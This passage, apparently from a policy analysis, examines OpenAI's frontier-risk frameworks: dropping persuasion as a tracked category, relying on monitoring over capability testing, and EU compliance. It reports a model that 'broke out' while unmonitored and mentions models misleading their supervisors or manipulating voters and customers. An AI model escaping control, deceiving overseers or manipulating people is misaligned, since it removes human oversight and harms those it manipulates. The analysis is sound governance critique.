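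OpenAI has given no sign that it plans to restore persuasion to its tracked categories. Its August announcement is about monitoring models, aligning them with human intentions and securing the computers they run on, and doesn't mention persuasion. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, is organized around how to contain models during research, test and monitor them inside the company, and prevent misuse after release. None of its headings refers to persuasion or manipulation.

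One part of the new approach could cover manipulation of OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI now monitors for attempts by a model to defeat safeguards, which would include misleading the people who supervise it. The August plan has no comparable protection for voters and customers. OpenAI can meet its European duties through the Frontier Governance Framework, so it could leave these groups out of the new Preparedness Framework without breaching the EU Code, provided it added the missing assessment to the Frontier Governance Framework.

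The August episode also bears on OpenAI's preference for monitoring over testing. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist told reporters that the company had left the model that broke out unmonitored because it had underestimated what the model could do. For manipulation, OpenAI proposes to rely on monitoring without first finding out how manipulative a model can be.
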